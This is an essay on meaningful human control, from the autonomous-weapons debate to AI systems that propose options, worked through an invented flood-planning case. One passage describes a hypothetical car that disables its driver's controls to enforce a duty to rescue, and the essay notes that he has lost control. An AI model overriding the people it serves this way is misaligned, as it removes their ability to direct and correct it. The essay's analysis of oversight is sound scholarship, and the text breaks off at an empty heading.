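# Meaningful human control as a standard for choosing among AI-generated options

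## Where the idea of meaningful human control comes from

Meaningful human control is the kind of human control over an AI system that ought to keep its results answerable to human reasons and responsibility. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013, in the debate on autonomous weapons, because they thought that a person's presence when a machine made a decision did not show that the person controlled it. Philosophers have since developed the idea into a general account, which is now relevant to far more ordinary software that proposes plans or advice and leaves the choice to a person. A person always makes the final decision with such software, but they may either steer the outcome or merely approve something that would have happened anyway, and the paperwork will look the same in both cases.

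### The phrase and what it added

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a UK organisation that works on legal controls over weapons. The government had promised parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that once an unmanned aircraft could search an area for a type of target and report what it found, it would be only "a small technical step" to let it fire based on its own sensor data. The Ministry thought this could be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. The two positions are compatible if "control" is defined loosely enough. Article 36 argued that there is always some human control, since nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any of the mission's parameters,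 and that this is plainly not sufficient.

Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and listed its requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. An individual attack may include several objects, but human control stops being meaningful if a system carries out many attacks that each need their own timely assessment of target, context and effects.

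The list rested on a view of the law. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No one can explain in general when harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to judge. The Ministry treated this judgment as a hard problem for software. Article 36 replied that the law has force because people who could break it choose not to.

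The common expression for human involvement was, and remains, "human in the loop". A system has a human in the loop if it cannot complete its task until a person takes some step, such as approving a target. The expression specifies when a person must act, but not what the person knows or could do differently. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, based the demand for more than this on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Requiring a human in the loop prevents the machine from acting alone, but it does not prevent a person from pressing the button without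 understanding why.

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that as the phrase spread, people were dropping the qualifier "over individual attacks". As a result, one speaker might mean control over a weapon system, another control over its critical functions, and a third control over each strike. The same ambiguity arises with software that proposes options, since a person may choose among the options without controlling which ones the software lists.

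### The light bulb and the pilot

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the best-known illustration in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They credit the idea to the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room with instructions to press a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired the weapon, but human control over it is far from meaningful.

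This person is fully in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire unless they press the button. Pressing it is a positive action by a human operator, so it literally meets one of Article 36's three requirements. But the person has no information about why the light came on or what happens after they press the button, and the instruction allows no reason not to press it.

Horowitz and Scharre compare this with a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, a computer guides the missile after launch, and the decision may take seconds. They still count this as meaningful control because the pilot uses that information, and his or her knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, to judge whether the engagement is lawful and appropriate. If they are right, neither relying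 on a machine for the facts nor deciding quickly rules out meaningful control by itself. Control depends on whether the person makes a judgement that could go either way.

Horowitz and Scharre drew three components from cases like these: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful; and engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that control is effective. They rejected a stricter list from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 demanded full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack. Since the catapult, soldiers have fired projectiles they could not call back at places they could not fully observe. The same objection applies in civilian life, because if no doctor or city planner has ever met a standard, with or without a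 computer, we cannot use it to identify what is new about the computer. Horowitz and Scharre also worried that the phrase would become a catchphrase without a clear definition, and anyone who proposes a list of criteria has to address that concern.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The paper begins with three ideas they think the phrase "meaningful human control" captures.

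First, a person can be in the loop without having control. They may be able to affect some parts of a process but not the more morally important ones, or they may lack the information or the options to affect it at all. The need for options matters a good deal when the machine's output is itself a list of options.

Second, causal influence is not enough for control. Someone may make a substantial difference to an outcome through intentional actions, yet be unable to respond appropriately under the circumstances or to appreciate what the system can do. Third, some forms of legal liability need only a causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Designating someone as responsible who had none of these is unfair, and courts will find it hard to enforce. If nobody else meets the conditions, there is a responsibility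 gap, meaning that no one qualifies to be held responsible for the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns the system's response to human reasons, and tracing concerns the understanding of at least one human behind the system. They meant these conditions to cover self-driving cars and other civilian systems as well as weapons.

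### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have pursued the matter mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so a single state can block them. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to the chair, though Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

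The report apparently does not define human control, judging by the accounts of people who negotiated or followed it. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, describes its contents in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after. He lists a characterisation of the weapons and a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, along with a specification of how people exercise them and of relevant measures. Neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentions a definition of control itself. A list of measures can be useful without defining control, but an operator who understood nothing could satisfy the two that Human Rights Watch (2026), commenting on a draft during the talks, singled out for retention: that only a human can change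 the system's target and mission parameters, and that someone can deactivate it.

The wording also changed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September, delegates spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", although Human Rights Watch had urged the group to link it to both nouns. Neither phrase includes "meaningful". Before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood these references to set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch reports that some states, including Russia and the United States, also weakened the text, which lost its references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

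The Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 then had to decide what to do with the report. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The conference instead gave the expert group a further mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, the group is to keep developing an instrument and recommend its legal form in 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome, while the UN's disarmament chief said the path to a binding instrument remained open.

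Supporters of binding rules far outnumber opponents. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states for negotiations in September, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 for a treaty during the conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Because decisions required consensus, their opposition was enough to block it.

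Both sides agree that human control matters, and their dispute is largely over who defines it. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with humanitarian law, and said states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. Austria wanted a common legal standard to avoid many different national interpretations. For at least two more years, each state can keep using its own definition.

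### From weapons that act to systems that only propose

All of this concerns machines that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, rather than software that only makes suggestions. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A decision support system informs, ranks, recommends or plans, and leaves the final decision to a person. It may, for example, flag relevant information or forecast what an enemy will do.

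Decision support systems only propose options, but they can still contribute to harm. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons belong to the mission phase, while decision support can enter at several points, including the early phases when people set objectives and choose targets. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may strike at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a human acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can turn this human safeguard into a "passive approver".

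This changes what the standard has to do. A weapon may have no human in the loop, but a decision support system always has one by design, so checking for one is no longer a useful test. The person with the light bulb was an extreme case in the debate on weapons, but is the ordinary risk with systems that propose options. That risk extends beyond armies, since hospitals, banks and city governments can use the same kind of software.

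The engineer Eric Drexler has recommended something like this division of labour as a general pattern for advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. He described a growing range of services with bounded tasks. Some systems design, some predict effects, and some check and criticise the work of others, while people set the goals and choose among the plans. The services can remain tools, even when no human could have devised the plans, provided that people make a real choice among them. If people simply approve the top-ranked plan, human goals no longer govern the result, and much of the contrast with an autonomous agent is lost.

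### Direction, selection and formal approval

"Choosing" is too broad a term, then, because it covers three relations a person can have to an option set, meaning the plans or recommendations that an AI system gives her. In direction, her reasons shape both which options exist and which one she takes. In selection, her reasons decide which option she takes but do not affect which options she is offered. In formal approval, she authorises an outcome that would have been the same whatever her reasons were.

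An invented case will show the difference. A city official has 40 million euros and asks a planning system how to cut flood damage. The system offers her three plans:

- (A) a higher river wall;
- (B) buying out 200 households;
- (C) water storage on farmland upstream.

She picks one.

Suppose she picks the wall. Her choice counts as direction if she told the system at the outset that she would not break up a neighbourhood if there was another way to protect it, sent back a first set of plans that ignored this, and took the wall from the second. It counts as selection if she supplied only the budget and the aim, read the three plans, and preferred the wall because it lets 200 families stay where they are. She would then have taken the farmland storage if she had cared more about leaving the riverbank open, but she could not have chosen a lower wall combined with a smaller storage area unless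 one of the plans offered that. Or she may have signed off on the wall only because it was first on the list, in which case she would have signed off on the buyout had it been first, whatever she thought about moving 200 families.

An official who accepts the first plan on the list every time can still be choosing, provided she would have refused it if her reasons had weighed against it. Disagreeing with the machine is not strong evidence of choice either, since an official who always takes the second plan to look independent uses her own reasons no more than one who automatically takes the first. Whether she is choosing depends on what she would have done if her reasons or the plans had been different, and the signed decision in the city's files doesn't record that.

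## The tracking condition applied to a set of options

### Responding to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the tracking condition from a theory of moral responsibility. Such theories often depend on what a person would have done if her reasons had been different. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say what they think a person needs to be morally responsible for an action, which they call "guidance control". She has it if the action comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons. A mechanism here is the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation or a phobia. The requirement that the mechanism be her own became the tracing condition, and responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition.

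In *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008), Todd and Tognazzini divide this responsiveness into two parts. The mechanism must be regularly receptive, which means that the person recognises sufficient reasons to act differently in a range of possible situations, and that these situations form an understandable pattern. It must also be weakly reactive, which means that in at least one such situation she acts differently because of the reason. Suppose someone pays 50 dollars for a concert ticket. She is receptive to the price if she would have seen that 5 million dollars was too much. But if she would not have seen that 6 million was also too much, the pattern makes no sense, and her responsibility for buying the ticket becomes doubtful. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot make himself go outside, recognises the reason to go but does not react to it.

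*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) applies the test by holding fixed the kind of mechanism that produced the action, varying the reasons, and checking whether the person responds suitably. She doesn't need the power to bring about these other situations. They only reveal a disposition of the mechanism she actually used, much as a glass that never falls is still fragile because it would break if it did.

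### Nozick's conditionals and the 2018 definition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restated responsiveness in terms they borrowed from Robert Nozick, who in 1981 had used the word "tracking" to explain what knowledge is. On Nozick's account, a person knows something if:

1. it is true;
2. she believes it;
3. if it were not true, she would not believe it;
4. if it were true, she would believe it.

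The last two are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in other circumstances. Philosophers usually assess them by looking at the possible situations most similar to the actual one.

Conditions 1 and 2 can hold by luck, even when the person has good evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a viewer who watches Federer serve for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, switches off the television, and concludes that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play then resumes, and Federer wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief is true and justified, but he would have held it even if Federer had lost, so condition 3 fails and he doesn't know who won.

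The same two conditionals can describe a device. Suppose a military commander relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks this fact when it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were not. A system that always reports "no children" satisfies the second conditional but not the first, even though it will be right for most targets.

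For meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require a second kind of tracking, in which the system's behaviour would change to match if the moral reasons of the relevant people changed. They add that the system must respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to whichever human moral reasons bear on the situation, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the human and the final effect. This goes beyond Nozick, because a planner that happened to respond to every relevant reason would still fall short if nobody could show that it did.

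Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give a shorter version, on which a system tracks a reason if and only if changing the reason would change what the system does. This version is convenient, but the change must also be an appropriate one. A flood-planning system that responded to the official's reason, "keep neighbourhoods together", by proposing larger buyouts would meet the shorter condition, but nobody would say it was under her control. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, says that to respond appropriately, a system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other, and decide what to do on that basis.

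### Wolves, huskies and snow

The standard example of failed tracking is an image classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present it as a system that learned from ordinary photographs and gave good results by tracking the wrong property. But in the original experiment, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the researchers deliberately caused the mistake by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

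The researchers tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Ten students said they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them the same images with an explanation of each prediction. The number who trusted the classifier fell to three, and 25 now mentioned the snow. The sample was small and there was no comparison group, so some students might have spotted the pattern on a second look even without the explanations. Still, more than a third of a fairly expert group initially trusted a classifier that could not tell the animals apart, even after seeing two errors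 that pointed to the problem.

The classifier's reliance on snow shows why a record of correct answers is weak evidence of tracking. If it were only ever given pictures of wolves in snow and huskies on grass, it would never make a mistake, even though it would mislabel a husky in snow. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, treats such shortcuts as failures of tracking in science too. His example is a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information mistakenly encoded in them.

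A flood planner could also rely on a misleading proxy, for example by estimating damage from past insurance claims. Streets where few people have insurance would then look safe, and the planner would put the defences where the insured property is. This failure to track the facts also undermines the planner's response to reasons. The official may want above all to protect people who could not afford to rebuild, and the planner may give that aim great weight, but she will still get plans that protect other people. Conversely, a planner can accurately count the households each plan would displace and give that number no weight. Better data would not fix this, because the planner has the right count but doesn't treat displacement as a reason against a plan.

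### What counts as the system

In the tracking condition, "the system" includes more than the software discussed so far. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the system's behaviour should vary with human reasons, they count the human operators and the interfaces that support their decisions as part of the system. Later work broadens the definition further. Kozlovski notes that for a self-driving car, the system includes the vehicle, its operators, the traffic environment and the legal and political arrangements around it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technologies for managing crises, similarly treats meaningful human control as a property of a whole sociotechnical system, from design and training through to deployment and review.

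In the flood case, the system consists of the planner, the screen that displays the plans, and the official, and it adopts a plan for the river. The official's reasons could affect which plan is adopted at two points, when the planner generates the options and when she selects one. The definition requires only that the final result respond to the relevant reasons, so her reasons need not affect both steps. This raises the question of whether a choice that responds to the relevant reasons can make up for a list of options that does not.

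One clear advantage of the broad reading is that planning software with no understanding of neighbourhoods can still be part of a system that responds to them, because the official who makes the choice does understand them. A drawback is that counting the official as part of the system makes it easy to credit the software with responsiveness that is entirely hers, or to assume she is being responsive when she is not.

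### Two planners for one river

Suppose that five plans are feasible, and that each would use the whole 40 million euros. The figures are as fictional as the city.

| Plan | Damage avoided (million euros) | Damage avoided per euro | Households moved | Land affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Higher river wall | 100 | 2.50 | 0 | Riverbank |
| B. Buyout of 200 households | 120 | 3.00 | 200 | Residential streets |
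| C. Water storage upstream | 90 | 2.25 | 0 | Farmland |
| D. Lower wall and smaller storage area | 80 | 2.00 | 0 | Riverbank and farmland |
| E. Raising houses above flood level | 70 | 1.75 | 0 | None |

The first planner ranks plans by avoided damage per euro and shows the official the top three, which are B, A and C. The list would be the same even if she cared most about keeping neighbourhoods together, because the ranking does not take into account how many households are moved. Only her pick would change. She would take A, whereas an official without that concern might take B.

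The second planner works from the aims she states, so her reasons affect which plans she sees as well as which one she picks. It removes the plans that conflict with her aims, unless that would leave none, and ranks the rest by the same measure as the first planner. If she asks it to keep neighbourhoods together, she sees A, C and D. If she asks for an open riverbank instead, she sees B, C and E. If she wants both, only C and E remain.

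This gives a counterfactual test for an option set, in which the official's reasons change while the planner and the facts about the river stay the same. If the list and her pick both change to fit her new reasons, she is directing the outcome. If only her pick changes, she is selecting, and if the same plan goes ahead regardless, her approval is formal. The first planner can pass every test of its response to the facts, since it would move the storage plan down the list if farmland became more expensive. But it would offer the same three plans to officials who wanted completely different things for the city.

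The list may also stay unchanged because no plan that leaves the riverbank open is possible for 40 million euros, in which case even a planner that responded to her aim would have nothing to add. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) proposes a technique that could help to identify such cases. It starts from a property that the user wants a plan to have and searches for the smallest change to the planning problem that would allow such a plan. If the search showed that an open riverbank needs another 15 million euros, the obstacle would be the budget, whereas if it showed that such a plan was already possible for 40 million, the obstacle would be the planner's objective.

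The second planner depends on what the official states, and few people can list everything they care about before they have seen a plan. Baum and colleagues discuss this difficulty for AI agents, which act on a person's behalf without asking at each step. They propose that the person write a "normative agenda" beforehand, containing the purposes of the task, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand back control. The agent tracks the agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda does. The agenda can be incomplete because the person revises it after inspecting the results.

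Their example is an academic whose software agent manages her correspondence. Each meeting it declines is declined for a good reason, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would have objected to this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal. Similarly, an official who chooses from many lists over several years could pick sensibly among three plans each time and not notice that the planner's ranking kept one kind of plan off every list.

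### How much a pick can carry

Selection from a short list also has a limit that comes from simple counting. The calculation is not part of the literature on meaningful human control, but it needs only basic information theory. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Let R stand for the official's reasons, P for her pick, and n for the number of options. Then, for a fixed list,

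I(R; P) ≤ H(P) ≤ log₂ n

where I(R; P) is the information that the pick carries about her reasons and H(P) is the uncertainty about the pick before she makes it. With three options, the most it can carry is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If she can also answer "none of these", the limit rises to log₂ 4, which is exactly 2 bits.

In practice, a pick will usually convey less than the limit, which it reaches only if all the options are equally likely beforehand and the official's reasons alone decide between them. An official who always takes the first plan conveys no information, and one who takes it nine times in ten and divides the rest of her picks equally between the other two conveys at most 0.57 bits per pick.

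For comparison, suppose the official has five concerns: keeping neighbourhoods together, leaving the riverbank open, preserving farmland, building quickly and protecting the poorest streets. She could rank these in 120 orders, and specifying one order takes about 6.9 bits. If her choice among three plans depends only on that order, at least 40 of the orders must lead to the same plan. Officials with quite different priorities will therefore choose the same plan.

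The bound covers only the official's pick, not anything else she might tell the planner. If she names her two most important concerns in order before it starts, she chooses among 20 possibilities, which can carry up to 4.3 bits. Follow-up questions can reveal more of her reasons if the planner uses them to revise its proposals, and three rounds of choosing from a fresh list of three could carry up to 4.75 bits. If the planner ignores the instructions she types, the limit stays at 1.58 bits, however carefully she writes them.

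Bits also don't measure importance. Whether 200 families have to move is a single yes-or-no question, but it may be the most important one in the decision. A list of 1,024 slightly different walls would raise the limit to 10 bits without helping an official who did not want a wall. The bound shows only that a choice from three plans cannot reflect everything the official cares about, however hard she thinks before choosing.

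### Is a right of refusal enough?

One could object that this asks too much of the planner. The official is part of the system, understands her reasons, and can refuse any plan that conflicts with them. If she picks A because it keeps the neighbourhood together, the outcome has tracked her reasons, and it shouldn't matter that the planner did not. On this view, any list of options meets the tracking condition as long as the person may say no and would do so for good reasons.

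Fischer's work on responsibility seems to support the objection. He distinguishes guidance control from "regulative control", which requires the power to do otherwise, and argues that responsibility needs only the first. In one of his examples, a driver steers her car to the right in the normal way. She doesn't know that the steering is faulty and that the car would have gone right even if she had tried to turn left. She still guides the car to the right. Likewise, the official who picks the wall for her own reasons guides that choice, and it may seem irrelevant that the list lacked a plan she never thought about.

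The two cases differ, however, because the fault in the steering played no part in the driver's actual turn, whereas the planner's objective affected the official's decision by removing D and E before she saw any options. If we hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated, as Fischer tells us to, we have to hold that filter fixed too. The official may well be responsible for picking A over B and C, but it doesn't follow that the whole system responds to her reasons for wanting something else.

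Suppose she wants nobody to lose their home, the riverbank to stay open and the farmland to stay in use. Only plan E does all three, but the first planner offers her B, A and C, so she cannot choose it. She can refuse all three, but she would only be signalling that something is wrong with the list, not which plan is missing. If the city then does nothing, the river remains as dangerous as before. A right of refusal lets her respond to reasons against the plans on offer, but not to a reason for an absent plan, unless her refusal leads to a new list that takes that reason into account, in which case she has started to direct the planner.

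A puzzle about Fischer and Ravizza's theory makes the same difficulty clearer. Todd and Tognazzini describe a man called Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise yours. Because he responds to so many other reasons, his mechanism seems to qualify as moderately reasons-responsive, but it seems wrong to blame him for failing to act on a reason he could not recognise. The problem remains if Tony cannot recognise anyone's pain as a reason but responds to every other type of reason. As one repair, Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that he be able to recognise the reason that applies in the case at hand.

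The first planner resembles Tony. Together with the official, it responds to cost, to flood damage, and to the fate of the 200 households. But it does not respond to the wish to spare homes, riverbank and farmland all at once, and if that wish matters most in this city, a good general record of responsiveness is irrelevant. We should therefore test an option set against the reasons that bear on the decision, rather than count how many kinds of reason it responds to.

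The reply to the objection applies only where some feasible plan that the official was not offered would have served her reasons better. If A is the best plan judged by her reasons, the narrow list has not left her with a worse one this time, although she may have no way of knowing that. Selecting from a list can also be enough if the list includes a good plan for each of the concerns likely to matter and for the important combinations of them. The reply also concerns the official's own reasons. The city council may have voted to rank flood plans by avoided damage per euro, in which case the first planner does follow human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the relevant reasons may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. Whose reasons should count is a separate question, but if the council's should, then the council is directing the outcome and the official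 is carrying out its policy.

### How reliable tracking has to be

Nozick's conditionals sound absolute (if there were children at the target, the system would report them), but systems based on machine learning give the right response only with some probability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not rule out such systems for this reason. They say we may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, though they give no figure, and that the threshold will vary with the system's purpose. A care robot, for example, should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

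The theory they started from is of little help here. Weak reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the person acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza thought one was enough because they held that a mechanism that can react to any such reason can react to all of them. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued that the requirement was inadequate, and *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) takes up his objection. Even if one is enough for people, it is far too few for software, because a planner that followed the official's instruction once in a thousand attempts would pass. Ratti prefers to treat control as a matter of degree, with a system under more control the more fully it meets the tracking and tracing conditions. This fits probabilistic systems better, though anyone deciding whether to buy a planner will still need to set a minimum degree of control.

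What the threshold measures matters even more. Suppose that nine out of ten officials want the most avoided damage per euro. The first planner will then give 90% of them a list that suits their aims, without responding to anyone's aims. As in the snow example, its results match what people want because of who happens to be asking. A better measure compares what happens when the official states an aim with what happens when she doesn't. If a planner leaves buyouts off 90% of its lists when she asks it to keep neighbourhoods together, and off 88% when she doesn't, her instruction accounts for two percentage points of the apparent compliance.

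Planners built on large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, can produce different lists from the same request, so a new list after a new instruction may be due to the instruction or to chance. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study what would have happened if a user who has seen one result had expressed a different intent, which is very close to the official's question. They model the user, the AI agent and the environment as a single causal system and generate a set of possible outcomes that is guaranteed to contain the true counterfactual outcome with high probability. In a test on wireless network control, this method did significantly better than running the agent again with the new intent. A wireless network is much easier to model than a city, but the work suggests that engineers can estimate counterfactuals of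 this kind.

The threshold should also depend on which mistakes the official can catch. Suppose she asks for plans that move nobody, and each plan on the list has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others. About 14% of lists of three will contain at least one plan that moves people. That may be tolerable, because she can read the number of households beside each plan and cross out any that moves people. If the planner instead omits a plan that would have suited her, she can't tell from the screen, so her review gives almost no protection against the mistake. An omission rate of 5% is therefore more serious than the same rate of visible errors.

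## Whose reasons the options must answer to

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons that a system tracks to be those of the people who design and deploy it, as well as those of its user. The designers of a planning system may want something different from what the official who reads its lists of options wants. If the system responds to the designers' reasons, it can be under meaningful human control even though the official has no influence on the options it offers her.

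### Control that belongs to someone else

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, welcome this consequence. They argue that a car can be under meaningful human control even if nobody is driving or supervising it, as long as it responds to the relevant plans of designers, policy-makers or society as a whole. The controller can also be a company or a state. A car could then drive itself more of the time and be under more human control than before, because people would exercise that control through its design and the rules of the road.

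This is less reassuring for someone choosing from a list. Suppose the company selling the flood planner chose to rank plans by avoided damage per euro because its first customers were insurers. The planner's rankings follow the company's reasons very well. If the company decided to count displaced households, the lists would change in every city that uses the software. The official's reasons determine only which of the three listed plans she selects, so the company is the one directing.

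If the city council had voted for the same measure, the official would see the same list and might well pick the same plan. No test of the planner's output could distinguish the two cases. They differ in who can change the measure and in whether the people living by the river can do anything about it. Residents can vote out a council, but they may not know that a software company made a choice on their behalf. We therefore learn little from hearing that a planner is under meaningful human control unless we also hear whose control it is.

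This control could also serve bad goals, depending on what we mean by a reason. Imagine a landowner who pays for a planner that always favours defences for fields he hopes to build on. The planner tracks his reasons perfectly if a reason is whatever moves a person to act, but his hope of profit may not qualify if a reason has to actually count in favour of a plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mostly use the first sense, since they count intentions and plans among the things a system should respond to. They leave open which reasons a particular system should track, and treat this as a question on which reasonable people may disagree.

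### Near and distant reasons

Even one person usually has several reasons for the same act. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a driver whose car steers right because she wants to leave the highway. She wants to leave it to go home, and she wants to go home to get an early night, which will help her do her job well the next day.

They place such reasons on a scale by how closely each one influences the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are simple and close to a single act, such as the intention to brake or steer right. Distal reasons are the plans, values and norms behind the act, and they affect what the system does only through more proximal ones. Only the order on the scale matters, so if someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, her reason is still proximal even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. The scale also helps to sort people by the reasons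 they typically supply. Drivers tend to supply more proximal reasons, while governments supply more distal ones through laws.

A fatal crash in 2016 shows what the scale adds. A Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the driver. The car responded to his proximal reasons, because it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention when its sensors had missed the lorry and he was no longer watching the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that it could have slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane once he failed to respond to its warnings. This extra automation would have given him more control, in the sense that the car would have done more of what he wanted.

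They also offer a simple rule for conflicts between reasons:

1. The system acts on a proximal reason when no more distal reason conflicts with it, and only then.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, the system responds to the most proximal.

Their example is Lucy, who dislikes technology and has refused to use her car's autopilot. She is driving home on a foggy night when the car starts beeping, cuts the engine and swerves around a wreck she has not seen. Until then, the car had let her drive because her wish to drive did not conflict with any more distant goal. Driving straight on would have conflicted with her plan to get home safely, so the car followed that plan.

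Her neighbour John reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. Here the more distal reason is a legal obligation to rescue, and it overrides both his wish to accelerate and his plan to go home. By the rule's standard, the car is under human control, although John has clearly lost control of it.

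The rule is too strict if taken literally. Suppose the driver who wants an early night sees an old friend at a petrol station and decides to stop. Stopping conflicts with her more distant aim of being well rested for work, so under the rule the car should drive on. Most people would rather have a car that stopped. Kozlovski objects to the scale because giving every reason a proximity value requires a common unit that may not exist. The objection seems a little unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio only need to put reasons in order. But they are wrong to treat the order of distance as an order of importance. They present the rule as only one possible policy, which favours safety and social rules, and say that designers could give more weight to individual freedom.

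### Meeting the request and missing the aim

With planning software, the usual conflict is between the words of a request and the aim behind them. Suppose the official types "no buyouts" because she wants a neighbourhood to stay together. The planner offers plan E, which raises the houses above flood level. It involves no buyouts, and the summary on her screen shows no households moved. But the tenants must live elsewhere during the year of building work, and they have no right to return at the old rent. Most of the neighbours may therefore be gone by the end, even though the plan follows her instruction exactly.

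"No buyouts" is the proximal reason, and keeping the neighbourhood together is the distal one. If the planner followed the two-clause rule and had access to the distal reason, it would drop plan E or add a right for tenants to return. But the request doesn't include the distal reason. A planner could try to infer it from the official's earlier choices, but a wrong inference would be hard to detect. For example, it might wrongly infer that she dislikes construction noise and remove every plan with a long building phase, and she wouldn't know why her list was shorter.

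Lucy's car had perhaps a second to avoid the wreck, but flood defences take years, so a planner has time to raise the conflict with the official. The planner could offer plan E with a note that tenants would have to leave for a year, and ask whether "no buyouts" was meant to prevent that. The two-clause rule settles conflicts on the person's behalf, which makes sense when a car has to act immediately but not when the person has a month to decide.

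### Reasons that move people and reasons that count

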